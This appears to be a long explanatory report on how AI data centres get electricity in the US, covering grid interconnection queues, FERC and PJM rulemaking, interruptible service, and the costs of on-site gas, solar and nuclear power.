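News reports on slow grid connections often quote two figures that describe the queue of power plants and storage projects, not how long a data centre waits for power. The projects in the queue total 2,600 GW, and their median wait is five years. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026), an article on a Goldman Sachs report, gives both figures. The five years run from a plant's application to its commercial operation, so they include the time its owner spends raising money and building.

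There is no equally well-known national figure for customers, partly because nobody keeps a single list of their requests. PJM has no queue for customers (PJM, 2026). Each utility in its region handles its own requests and reports the expected demand to PJM once a year. ERCOT keeps a list, which totalled about 474 GW when the governor of Texas ordered his audit.

The generators' queue still matters to the developer. In a region with no spare supply, the site can't have firm service until somebody builds more power plants, and those plants have to wait in the queue. The customer's substation may be ready years before the plants meant to supply it.

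### Duplicate and speculative requests

Applying for power costs little compared with getting it late, so a developer who wants a single 1 GW site may apply to four utilities and build where it first gets a good offer. If each utility counts the request in full, their forecasts will together include 4 GW of demand for a 1 GW data centre. Other applicants have no tenant and no money to build, and hope to sell a site with a place in the queue. Utilities struggle to spot duplicate requests because developers use shell companies, so two requests for the same project can arrive under unrelated names.

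Texas is the most extreme case, with 474 GW in its queue. That is more than five times the state's record peak demand of 85.5 GW, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). ERCOT has projected that demand may reach 145 GW by 2031, according to Klug's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. That is about 60 GW above the record. Even if data centres accounted for all of the growth, only about an eighth of the queue would be drawing power by then.

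Signed contracts are better evidence of future demand than requests, but they can also overstate it. Data Center Dynamics reported that Dominion had 40 GW of contracted data centre power in December 2024, up 88 per cent in five months. PJM, whose region includes Dominion, serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. Dominion alone had therefore contracted for as much as the high end of PJM's 2030 forecast for the whole region. Some of those contracts may be for the 2030s, and some customers may never use all the power they signed for.

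Bad forecasts are expensive because grid operators use them to decide how much new supply to buy. PJM planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply to cover the growth in data centres. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink to 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). A shortfall is the gap between forecast demand and available supply, both of which are much larger, so a modest drop in forecast demand can nearly eliminate it. If PJM had bought the full amount and the expected customers had never come, someone else would have had to pay for it.

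PJM now requires utilities to report whether each customer has signed a contract and to ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere. For the near-term years of its forecast, it looks for firm commitments, such as a construction contract. The Energy Department also wants PJM to track whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. PJM could then see how often each kind of commitment leads to a working project and discount later commitments accordingly.

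Texas combined several remedies in Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that applies to customers of 75 MW or more. It sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for the first screening study and requires proof of site control. Applicants must also disclose any similar request that, if approved, would lead them to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The law also directs the state commission to set standards for financial security and lets ERCOT require that new large customers be disconnected in grid emergencies.

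The fee is too small to deter anyone planning a $30 billion site, but the security is more serious. *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (Soos, 2026) reports that most applicants for ERCOT's first batch study had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, which should discourage a speculator with little capital, but a trillion-dollar company could still keep several requests open. If it gets the money back when it withdraws, each spare gigawatt request costs it about $3.5 million a year at a 7 per cent cost of capital, far less than a few months' delay to the site it does build. Disclosure will probably do more than deposits to prevent duplicate requests from rich companies.

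Speculative requests can also force engineers to repeat studies, a problem ERCOT addresses by studying applicants in batches. When engineers study applicants one at a time, they assume that earlier applicants will connect. If one drops out, they may have to redo every study behind it. In a batch, they study everyone together and divide the available capacity among them. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes the first round, Batch Zero, as a system-wide study of large customers whose projects meet set standards of maturity and commitment. The rules in ERCOT (2026) separate projects that are far enough along to need no further study from those that ERCOT will study and allocate capacity to.

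ERCOT planned to tell applicants their category in August 2026 and publish a transmission plan in autumn 2027. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the audit of the data centre interconnection queue. Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on local communities could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT announced almost immediately that it would miss the August deadline. It later aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), and in mid-October it was still revising the questions for some applicants.

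The audit may well remove some phantom projects, but it also delays real ones. BloombergNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, less than a tenth of the $4 billion that a year of idle servers costs. The figure is presumably lower because the pause is shorter and many of these developers haven't bought servers yet.

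### Who makes the rules

Until recently, each utility and state largely decided how a customer connected to the grid. FERC had detailed rules for connecting power plants to the interstate grid, but not for connecting customers. On 23 October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to write rules for large customers too. The department can propose rules, but FERC decides whether to adopt them. The department argued that a data centre connected directly to the interstate transmission system uses a federally regulated service, so federal rules should govern its connection. The proposal covered sites of 20 MW or more and recommended standard study deposits, joint studies of customers and generators, and making the new customer pay for all the grid upgrades it causes.

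State regulators objected because a data centre, however large, is a retail customer. If FERC controlled the connection, a state could find it harder to decide whether, where and on what terms its utilities serve such customers. The Energy Department replied that the states would keep their authority over retail sales and the siting of power plants. But a utility can't sell power to a site it can't connect, so in practice control over retail sales is hard to separate from control over connections.

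FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties and then took a narrower approach. On 18 June 2026 it issued a separate order to each of the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators for California, New York and New England. Each operator had to either show why its tariff (the published rules and charges for using the grid) was still fair or propose changes. The FERC announcement lists five areas of reform. The details below come from White & Case.

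| Area | What FERC wants the operators to address |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | Clear rules for sites of 50 MW or more, studies of 60 to 90 days, stricter proof of readiness as a request advances, and disclosure of similar requests |
| Costs | A guaranteed minimum payment towards the grid, and public data on what each large customer's upgrades cost |
| Co-location | Rules for data centres beside power plants or with generation of their own |
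| Flexible customers | Temporary service while upgrades are under way, and new services for customers who can limit their demand |
| Nearby generation | Faster studies for power plants within two substations of the customer they serve |

Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) explains that when a utility takes on a gigawatt customer, the utility or another supplier usually has to request more transmission service on that customer's behalf. FERC claims exclusive authority over that request, the study that follows and the cost of the upgrades, because the cost feeds into the transmission rates it regulates. It did not claim authority over the customer's connection itself. The states still control the terms of the retail sale, who may sell to the customer, and siting and construction.

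This is easier to defend than the Energy Department's version, since FERC has always regulated transmission service. But a state that is unhappy with a 60-day study or a new credit requirement could still say that FERC is regulating the customer through the supplier. White & Case also question whether the evidence, which FERC gathered for a single national rule, is specific enough to support findings against six different operators. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned the states that if they moved too slowly, the agency would use more of its authority: "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced".

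FERC has since applied the limit to a grid operator. In October 2026 it rejected PJM's plan to curtail some large customers, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

The orders also don't apply in ERCOT or in the large parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional operator, although FERC has kept the original rulemaking open for those other regions. Of the three largest AI sites in Epoch AI's data, the orders cover only Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which is in PJM, and not Colossus 2 in Memphis or Stargate in Abilene.

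### The grid operators' replies

The operators had until 17 August 2026 to answer but could ask for up to 90 more days, according to Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs*. Five of them filed broad changes in November, Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Those other than PJM focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generating capacity, and making costs public, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

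PJM's plan would change the process most. It would study new power plants and the transmission service for large customers together, in one year instead of two. According to PJM (2026), applicants would learn roughly where they stand from a quick early screening, and those who continued would then have to meet stricter readiness and financial requirements sooner than they do now. States would see which upgrades the data centres had caused and could bill the data centres for them.

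Studying new loads and new power plants together makes engineering sense. A data centre may overload a line that a new power plant next to it would relieve. If engineers study the data centre first and the plant a year later, they may order an upgrade that the plant would have made unnecessary.

But it also makes customers depend on generators. Power plant developers often withdraw, and if the study relied on a plant that is never built, engineers may have to find another way to serve the data centre. Customers could then face some of the delays in the generators' queue. In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, John Miller (2026) of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy power, expects the plan to slow both new plants and new customers. His members want quick connections, so their opposition deserves some weight. PJM is counting on the stricter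 entry requirements to keep out the projects most likely to withdraw, but nobody will know whether that works until the first group has gone through the process.

PJM's year is also four times the 90 days that FERC considers the maximum for a customer's study. The two periods are not strictly comparable because PJM's also covers power plants, but a data centre that needs no new plant nearby might reasonably ask why it should wait for one. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

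## Faster connection in return for interruptible supply

A developer who asks for firm service has to wait until the grid can supply the site even in the most strained hour of the year. The grid could probably supply it already in most other hours. A customer who agrees to use less power when the grid is strained may therefore be able to connect years before the new power plants and lines are built. Factories have signed interruptible contracts for decades, usually to get cheaper power, while AI developers want them in order to connect sooner.

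### How much spare room the grid has

The best-known estimate comes from Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), which studied 22 grid areas that serve 95 per cent of the country's peak demand and found that average demand was only 53 per cent of the peak. Much of the equipment a region needs during a heatwave is therefore little used on a mild April night.

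To estimate how much new demand would fit, Norris and colleagues took each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and treated its highest summer and winter peaks as ceilings that the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour. If the ceiling is 100 GW and the new load is 5 GW, the new load runs in full when existing customers use 92 GW, but it has to drop by 3 GW when they use 98 GW, because the total would otherwise be 103 GW. The researchers adjusted the size of the new load until such cuts added up to a chosen share of the energy it could have used, averaged over the nine years.

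| Share of energy given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The 76 GW in the top row is about a tenth of national peak demand. In theory, it would be enough for all the growth in the Berkeley forecast, in which the average power draw of American data centres rises by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030.

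The 0.25 per cent is a share of energy, not time. The new load had to reduce its power use in 85 hours of the year, or about 1 per cent. The average cut was about a quarter, and in 73 of those hours the load could keep at least half its power. The interruptions lasted 1.7 hours each, so there were about 50 a year. A data centre that can reduce its work to match each cut loses the equivalent of 22 full hours a year (0.25 per cent), while one that has to stop completely whenever its supply falls loses all 85.

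Spare grid capacity also shrinks as customers use it. Going from 76 GW to 98 GW of new load raises the energy curtailed each year from about 1,660 to 4,290 gigawatt-hours. If the last 22 GW to connect absorbed the whole increase, they would lose 1.4 per cent of their energy, more than five times the rate for the first 76 GW. Later customers may therefore get much worse terms than early ones, unless all customers share the cuts.

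Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate. It could be too high because they apply the summer ceiling to spring and autumn, when plant owners do much of their maintenance and the grid could not serve a summer peak. It could also be too low because they ignore the reserves that utilities keep above the highest peak they have seen. Where wind and solar supply a lot of the power, the hours of greatest shortage may not be the hours of highest demand. The nine-year average also doesn't show how bad the worst years were, and a developer signing a contract needs to know how long the cuts would last in a severe winter.

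The study finds room in PJM for 13 GW of new load at 0.25 per cent curtailment and 24 GW at 1 per cent. If data centres add the 30 GW that PJM forecasts by 2030, some of them will need new power plants even if all of them are willing to be curtailed at these rates.

### Local lines need a different kind of cut

The Duke study's biggest omission is transmission limits. It treats each area as if power from any plant could reach any customer, and Norris and colleagues warn that a flexible customer could still overload the lines near its site.

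In the earlier example, a substation with two 900 MW lines serves existing customers, who use 700 MW at the peak, and a new 1,000 MW data centre. Firm service for the data centre required a third line. Under interruptible service, the data centre could run at full power while both lines work. If one line failed at the peak, the other could carry only 900 MW, and the data centre would have to drop from 1,000 MW to 200 MW almost at once.

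Line failures are rare, so the site might go years without such a cut. But the cut would take away 80 per cent of the load without warning, whereas planners can often forecast a hot afternoon a day ahead. A sudden drop of 800 MW can also push the voltage up, as the Virginia disconnections did. A contract that covers only the Duke kind of cut would not let this customer connect early.

A developer with interruptible service still needs a substation at the site with enough transformers to carry the full gigawatt, and may wait more than two years for the transformers. If work on the region's lines and power plants would have taken longer than that, interruptible service saves the difference.

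### How a data centre can draw less

A data centre may not have to stop computing when it is curtailed, because the grid operator cares only about how much power the site takes from the grid. Norris and colleagues also treat the use of on-site generation as curtailment.

Training is the easiest work to postpone. The operator can save a run's progress, pause the run and resume it when the shortage ends, or keep it going with the chips slowed down. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so its power use falls by a larger percentage than its speed. In a large run whose chips continually exchange results, the operator would probably slow them all equally, because otherwise the fast chips would have to wait for the slow ones.

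Answering users' requests is harder to postpone than training. Norris and colleagues quote an EPRI estimate that training accounts for about 30 per cent of a model's annual energy use and answering requests for about 60 per cent. A company with several sites can send requests to another site only if it has spare chips. A heatwave may also strain neighbouring grids at the same time. Google already reschedules some work and wants to move it between sites as well.

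Turning down cooling frees up less power than it used to. Norris and colleagues put cooling at 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy use. At a peak PUE of 1.2, though, everything except the computing equipment accounts for only 17 per cent of the site's draw, and the chips would overheat if the operator turned much of that off.

Batteries let the chips keep working during a cut. A battery that could supply 500 MW for four hours would cover many of the cuts in the top row of the table for a gigawatt site, but it might run out in a long winter storm. Backup generators can run for as long as they have fuel, and most data centres already have them. They usually burn diesel, and air-quality rules often limit their use outside emergencies. The Nicholas Institute at Duke notes a concern that diesel generators would run more often if grid operators disconnected data centres at peak times. Running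 them for fifty interruptions a year would expose people near a gigawatt site to a lot of diesel exhaust.

### What the trials have shown

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) tested the software approach on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. The targets were set after consultation with the two local utilities. In each event the cluster had to cut its power by 25 per cent, hold the cut for three hours and take 15 minutes to ramp down and up. It also had to stay below its earlier level after the event, since a rush to catch up could cause a second peak. The cluster met these targets and kept the jobs within their agreed performance limits. It also responded to a simulated emergency modelled on California's power shortage of August 2020.

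*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a later trial with a wider range of signals, in which the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. One test replayed the surge in British electricity demand when millions of households switch on appliances during a break in a televised football match. Another replayed a 2019 British grid emergency that followed a lightning strike. In the football test, high-priority jobs ran at nearly their normal speed.

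These results are encouraging for control but less informative about lost computing. If the urgent jobs keep almost all their speed while the cluster uses less power, the other jobs must slow down more. That works when a site has enough work that can wait, which may not be the case at a site devoted to one huge training run or to users who expect an answer in seconds.

A gigawatt site would also be about ten thousand times as large as the Phoenix cluster, whose 256 chips draw roughly 0.1 MW at full power. A 25 per cent cut at the larger site would be 250 MW. Spread over 15 minutes, that is about 17 MW a minute, just inside the 20 MW a minute that Southern Company allows. The Phoenix ramp would suit a forecast shortage on a grid with that limit, but it would be much too slow for the failed line.

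Data centres have also taken part in real grid programmes. According to Norris and colleagues, Google has reduced non-urgent computing during periods of grid stress in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. Bitcoin miners in Texas have made the deepest cuts. One at times cut its demand by 95 per cent, and in one month earned more from demand response than from mining.

### What it costs to idle the chips

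AI companies are less likely than Bitcoin miners to accept interruptions, because AI chips cost so much more than the power they use. A gigawatt site's servers lose $4 billion of value each year, or about $600 for every MWh the site uses, which is ten times the price of cheap grid power. A few hours of high electricity prices will therefore rarely persuade the owner to switch them off.

The total cost of the interruptions is still small. Partial cuts that lose 0.25 per cent of a year's computing waste about $10 million of the servers' $4 billion annual cost. If work has to stop completely in all 85 affected hours, the waste is about $39 million. If the loss is measured in revenue instead, at occamedge's estimate of $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt-year, it is $25 to $30 million with partial cuts and around $100 million or a little more with complete stops. Restarting big training runs would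 add to each figure.

For a company with idle servers, annual losses of $39 million from interruptions would take a century to exceed the cost of a one-year delay. For a developer that has built the site but not ordered servers, the delay would cost $0.7 billion, which the losses would take about 18 years to exceed. In both cases, connecting a year earlier is worth far more than a few years of light interruptions would cost.

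The bargain gets much worse with more hours of interruption. In the bottom row of the table, partial cuts would waste $200 million a year, but a site that had to stop completely would be down for 21 per cent of the year and waste more than $800 million. A developer should care much more about the maximum number of hours in the contract than about a modest discount on the power.

Despite this arithmetic, data centres have seldom taken part in demand response. Norris and colleagues point to contracts that penalise operators for downtime, and to payments too small to justify the effort. A promise of 99.9 per cent availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. In a building with several tenants, the landlord also has to get them all to agree on who will slow down and who gets the money. An AI company that runs its own site doesn't have to negotiate with tenants, and it can promise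 lower availability to customers who don't need an immediate answer.

### The terms on offer

An interruptible contract must specify who can call for a cut, how deep and how fast it must be, how many hours a year it may last, and when firm service begins. Some Californian programmes limit interruptions to 180 hours a year or ten events a month. The 85 hours in the Duke study would be well under the 180-hour limit, although a bad year might exceed it.

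In 2022 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, set up an interim process for large customers who wanted to connect within two years. ERCOT proposed to study customers that could follow its dispatch instructions as flexible loads, so that more megawatts could connect. More than 750 MW of computing load had registered for this kind of dispatch by 2023, according to Norris and colleagues. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric later started a pilot, Flex Connect, which gives some customers faster access if they reduce demand when the local system is full.

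FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) lists SPP's special procedures for "High Impact Large Loads" among recent attempts to deal with such customers. SPP has also developed a conditional service for customers who don't yet have firm supply. They connect early, and SPP can curtail them when power or transmission runs short. They move to firm service once the missing plants or lines are ready. If those are late, the data centre stays interruptible for longer than its developer planned.

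PJM has firm and non-firm options for data centres beside power plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC's June 2026 orders pushed all six grid operators it regulates towards similar services.

Some companies have made their own agreements, but there is no standard contract yet. In August 2025 Google announced contracts with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority under which it would reduce machine-learning work when their grids were strained. OpenAI's contract in Georgia includes a flexibility clause covering 1 GW. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found utilities and data centre companies willing to trade flexibility for faster connection but still looking for common operating guidelines.

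If planners plan for one fewer power plant because a customer has promised to cut 500 MW when supply is short, and the customer keeps running, other people may lose power. A penalty afterwards wouldn't help those people. The utility needs its own way to disconnect the site, which is why Texas Senate Bill 6 provides for disconnection in emergencies.

### The case for compulsory cuts

Voluntary contracts don't solve the problem of customers who want firm service, bring no new supply and connect anyway, and PJM has many of them on the way. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction, which bought generating capacity for the year starting June 2028, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability. Only 525 MW of the capacity bought came from new plants and upgrades.

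If its region runs short of power, PJM's last resort is to order utilities to cut off customers. Without a special rule, those could be homes and small shops. People who want data centres to be cut off first argue that data centres are causing most of the growth in demand, often have backup power, and knew about the shortage when they chose to build. The threat of being cut off may also encourage data centres to pay for new power plants.

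The stronger argument for interrupting data centres before other customers is that an outage can do them less harm. Losing power on a freezing night can kill people, while a data centre with batteries may only have to postpone training for a few hours. The argument that new data centres are to blame for the strain on the grid is weaker, because in a peak hour an old data centre, or any other customer using the same amount of power, strains it just as much.

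PJM's independent market monitor went further, asking FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centres only when it had enough generation and transmission to serve them reliably. FERC unanimously refused because the monitor had not shown that PJM's existing rules were unfair or that PJM was breaking them, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026). RTO Insider reports that FERC's March 2026 order still acknowledged the "very important issues" in the complaint.

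### PJM's plan

PJM's own approach was to let the customers connect and make them interruptible. It proposed an early version in 2025 and revised it that September because of strong opposition. Under the revised version, customers without matching supply would have paid for transmission but not for generating capacity, according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned, PJM Revises Sept. 15 (UPDATED)*. At the latest auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, a gigawatt customer would save about $119 million a year. That is more than most of the estimates above for the cost of light interruptions, so some data centres might have saved money overall.

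On 13 August 2026 PJM asked FERC to approve a new version, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, for new customers of 50 MW or more, starting in June 2027. PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) says that if a 30 MW site grew to 60 MW, the added 30 MW would count as new large load. Customers could avoid the service by contracting for new capacity of their own, and those covered by PJM's special purchase of new supply would also be exempt.

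In a shortage, PJM would calculate how much demand to cut and divide the cut among its zones in proportion to each zone's new large load without matching supply. If PJM needed to cut 1,000 MW, and two zones had 3,000 MW and 1,000 MW of such load, the first would have to cut 750 MW and the second 250 MW. States and local distribution companies would then decide which customers to cut and how, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

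Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that PJM would make these cuts early in an emergency, before calling on its pre-emergency demand response, the customers it pays to be ready to use less. The new data centres would not be paid for the cuts. PJM reasoned that they had brought no supply, whereas the paid customers are part of the supply that everyone else has bought.

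Gayed reports that PJM would also stop buying capacity for the uncovered customers, starting with the auction for 2029/30. Other customers would then not have to pay higher prices to secure power for data centres. But lower demand in the auction would mean less money for developers of new power plants, which could prolong the shortage.

Whether PJM's plan would have led to new power plants depends on how much money data centres expected to lose from interruptions. If they expected to lose only tens of millions of dollars a year, many would probably have accepted the interruptions, because new supply costs far more and takes years to add. For example, Google has agreed to buy 890 MW of added output from existing nuclear plants owned by Constellation, which will invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades. The first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. Under PJM's plan,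 a customer relying on such a deal would have stayed interruptible until the new capacity arrived.

### Why FERC rejected most of it

On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected the interim service and the rules for customers bringing their own capacity. Its main objection was that the plan intruded on the states' authority over retail sales. The order, as quoted by Gayed, found that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC objected even though the plan left the final choice to states and distribution companies, because PJM's rules would already have decided which group of customers had to bear the cuts.

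Howland reports that FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. An obvious basis for that objection is that old and new data centres strain the grid equally. FERC did accept the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, and PJM may file a new plan.

The decision largely leaves it to the states to choose whether data centres should be cut first, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes. A state could require its utilities to offer new data centres only interruptible service until enough supply exists, and the registry would help to identify the customers concerned. But the states in PJM share the same pool of power plants. A state that acts alone could lose data centres to a neighbour offering firm service, where they would still draw on the same short supply.

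## Power plants built at or beside the data centre

A developer who will accept neither a long wait for a grid connection nor regular interruptions to supply can build a power plant on site. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that on-site generation was the most practical way to power the next AI data centres, partly because gas turbines could readily supply hundreds of megawatts. Many developers reached the same conclusion, and buyers of large turbines now face a long wait too.

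### Isolated, backed up or co-located

People use "off-grid", "behind the meter" and "co-located" loosely, sometimes for the same project, but the differences between them determine who has to plan for a breakdown and who pays for the grid.

An isolated site has no link to the grid. Its owner pays no grid charges but must have enough spare generators to keep the site running when some fail. The owner must also keep the frequency steady without help from the grid. The 24 MW jump in the IEA's example would barely affect a regional grid supplying 100 GW, but it is 2.4 per cent of the output of a gigawatt plant. If demand from ten such blocks jumped at once, the generators could shut down automatically to prevent damage, so an isolated AI site needs large batteries even if all its power comes from gas.

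A data centre can run mainly on its own power plant and draw on the grid when the plant fails. It then needs fewer spare generators, because the utility and the grid operator plan for the failures covered by its backup contract. They must keep lines and power plants ready for a customer that may use them only a few days a year, so they usually charge for the megawatts reserved as well as the energy used.

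A co-located data centre connects to a power plant that also supplies the grid. Under FERC's definition, quoted in Troutman Energy Report, the data centre is on the plant's side of the point where the plant joins the transmission system. The grid operator plans for the plant's failure, as it does for any other plant. The service the data centre has bought determines its charges and whether the operator also plans to supply the data centre if the plant fails.

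Many developers plan to run their data centres on their own turbines until the grid connection is ready, and then keep the turbines as backup.

### How many spare turbines an isolated gigawatt needs

Mississippi has given xAI a permit for 41 gas turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The turbines average about 29 MW each, so a site drawing a full gigawatt would need 35 of them running at once.

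Suppose each turbine is out of action 5 per cent of the time, for repairs or maintenance, and that the turbines fail independently. With n turbines, the chance that exactly k are out is:

n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n − k)

The site is short of power whenever more turbines are out than it has spares. Adding up those chances and multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year gives:

| Spare turbines | Turbines in total | Hours a year short of full power |
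|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | 1,055 |
| 5 | 40 | 122 |
| 6 | 41 | 34 |
| 7 | 42 | 9 |
| 8 | 43 | 2 |

Seven spare turbines give about 99.9 per cent availability, but the site needs twelve if each turbine is out 10 per cent of the time. Large turbines need far more spare capacity. Three 400 MW units can supply 1 GW, but the site needs two more to limit shortages to about ten hours a year, so it must build 2 GW of plant to meet 1 GW of demand.

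With only three spare turbines, the site is short of power about an eighth of the time, but usually by one or two turbines out of 35, and it loses only 0.5 per cent of its energy. If the operator can slow the chips to match the available power, the shortfall wastes about $20 million of server value a year. Financing four more turbines at $2,000 per kilowatt would cost about the same each year, so an owner who can tolerate slightly slower training has little reason to buy all seven spares.

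The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the turbines fail independently. All 42 probably burn gas from the same pipeline, so a freeze or rupture that stopped the gas would shut down the spare turbines too. An isolated site needs a second pipeline or fuel stored on site, or its owner has to accept that it may lose power for days.

### Comparing the types of plant

Contract prices for on-site power are mostly confidential, but its cost can be estimated from construction and fuel. If the owner pays lenders and investors 10 per cent of the construction cost each year, and the plant runs at 75 per cent of its capacity on average, every $1,000 per kilowatt of construction cost adds about $15 to the cost of each MWh. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, a large combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, burns about $26 of gas per MWh. A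 small turbine that doesn't reuse its exhaust heat burns about $40 of gas per MWh.

The table assumes construction costs of $2,500 per kilowatt for large gas plants, $2,000 for small turbines and engines, and $3,500 for fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. The gas figures exclude maintenance and spares.

| Plant | Delivery | Rough cost per MWh | Reliability | Carbon dioxide per MWh |
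|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Often more than five years | $65 | One failure removes hundreds of megawatts | 0.35 tonnes |
| Small turbines and engines | Months if rented, though waits are growing | $65–70 | One failure removes 10 to 30 MW | 0.45–0.55 tonnes |
| Fuel cells | Perhaps a year, within the limits of factory output | $80, plus replacement cells | Many small modules, so failures are small | 0.37 tonnes |
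| Solar and batteries with gas backup | About two years | $135 | Depends on the backup after several cloudy days | About 0.05 tonnes |
| Existing nuclear | At once if running; 2028–2032 for restarts and upgrades | $55–70 to produce; the price may be higher | Very steady, but refuelling takes weeks and a failure can remove a gigawatt | None |
| New reactors | 2030s | Over $200 at the cost of the last ones built | No record yet for the new designs | None |

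The five-year wait comes from *AI is going to run out of power* by Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government. Horton also says portable turbines are taking longer to get as more data centres seek them. The nuclear figures use 90 per cent utilisation and running costs of $30 per MWh. The construction cost for new reactors is based on the two finished at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, which cost roughly $35 billion for 2.2 GW.

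Including spare turbines changes how the gas plants rank on cost. An isolated site with large turbines needs 2 GW of plant, which raises the cost to about $100 per MWh. With small turbines, including seven spares, the cost is about $77 per MWh, even though small turbines burn 50% more fuel. A gigawatt site running on small turbines all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 2.3 million from a combined-cycle plant.

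Every option in the table except new reactors costs less than the $180 per MWh that a developer with idle servers could pay to get power a year sooner. These developers will therefore mostly choose whichever option they can get first. For now, that is often small gas turbines, which are among the dirtiest options.

### Can solar panels and batteries avoid the queue?

The *Offgrid AI* white paper argues that a developer could power a data centre with a private network of solar panels and batteries. Factories make both quickly and in huge numbers, so the developer could build the network without waiting for a grid connection or a large turbine.

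A gigawatt site that averages 750 MW needs about 3 GW of solar panels in a sunny region, where panels average a quarter of their rated output. Short winter days and battery losses raise that to perhaps 4 GW. Running the site through 14 hours of darkness takes about 11 GWh of batteries. At $1 million per megawatt of panels and $200,000 per MWh of batteries, they cost $6.2 billion in total, or $94 per MWh of electricity.

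Batteries sized for one night can't cover a cloudy week, during which the site would use 126 GWh, so it also needs gas generators large enough to carry almost the whole load. Solar saves most of the fuel and nearly all the emissions, but the site still needs most of its turbines. The backup generators and their fuel bring the total cost to about $135 per MWh.

Horton accepts that solar panels and batteries are quick to make and could power a 100 MW data centre, but thinks they would fail at a gigawatt. A private network of that size needs custom-built high-voltage transformers, just as the public grid does, and Horton reports that these have recently taken five years or more to arrive. That is twice the average wait Wood Mackenzie found in 2025, perhaps because the average includes smaller transformers.

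The objection is a good one, but it applies equally to a grid connection or a large gas plant, since both also need big transformers. It shows that solar won't let a gigawatt site skip the queue, but not that solar is slower than the alternatives.

A developer might also avoid the largest transformers by building ten 100 MW blocks, each with its own solar panels, batteries and servers, though nobody has yet run a gigawatt site this way. At about six acres per megawatt, 4 GW of panels cover 24,000 acres, or 37 square miles, so each block would be about two miles across and could move its power at medium voltage. The server halls would be miles apart, which is tolerable because developers now synchronise training over longer distances. But separate blocks can't share spares, so ten blocks with four working turbines and three spares each would need 70 turbines, against 42 for a single pooled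 plant.

### Google's mixed plant in Texas

Google's Meitner Energy Center, under construction in the Texas Panhandle, combines a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar and batteries, according to Intersect (2026), the energy developer that Google bought in March. Clean sources are to supply most of the site's power from the first day, with on-site gas supplying the rest. Particle.news' *Google Breaks Ground on Meitner Energy Center in Texas Panhandle* describes the site as behind the meter and puts its planned battery storage at about 3 GWh. That could run a 500 MW load for six hours.

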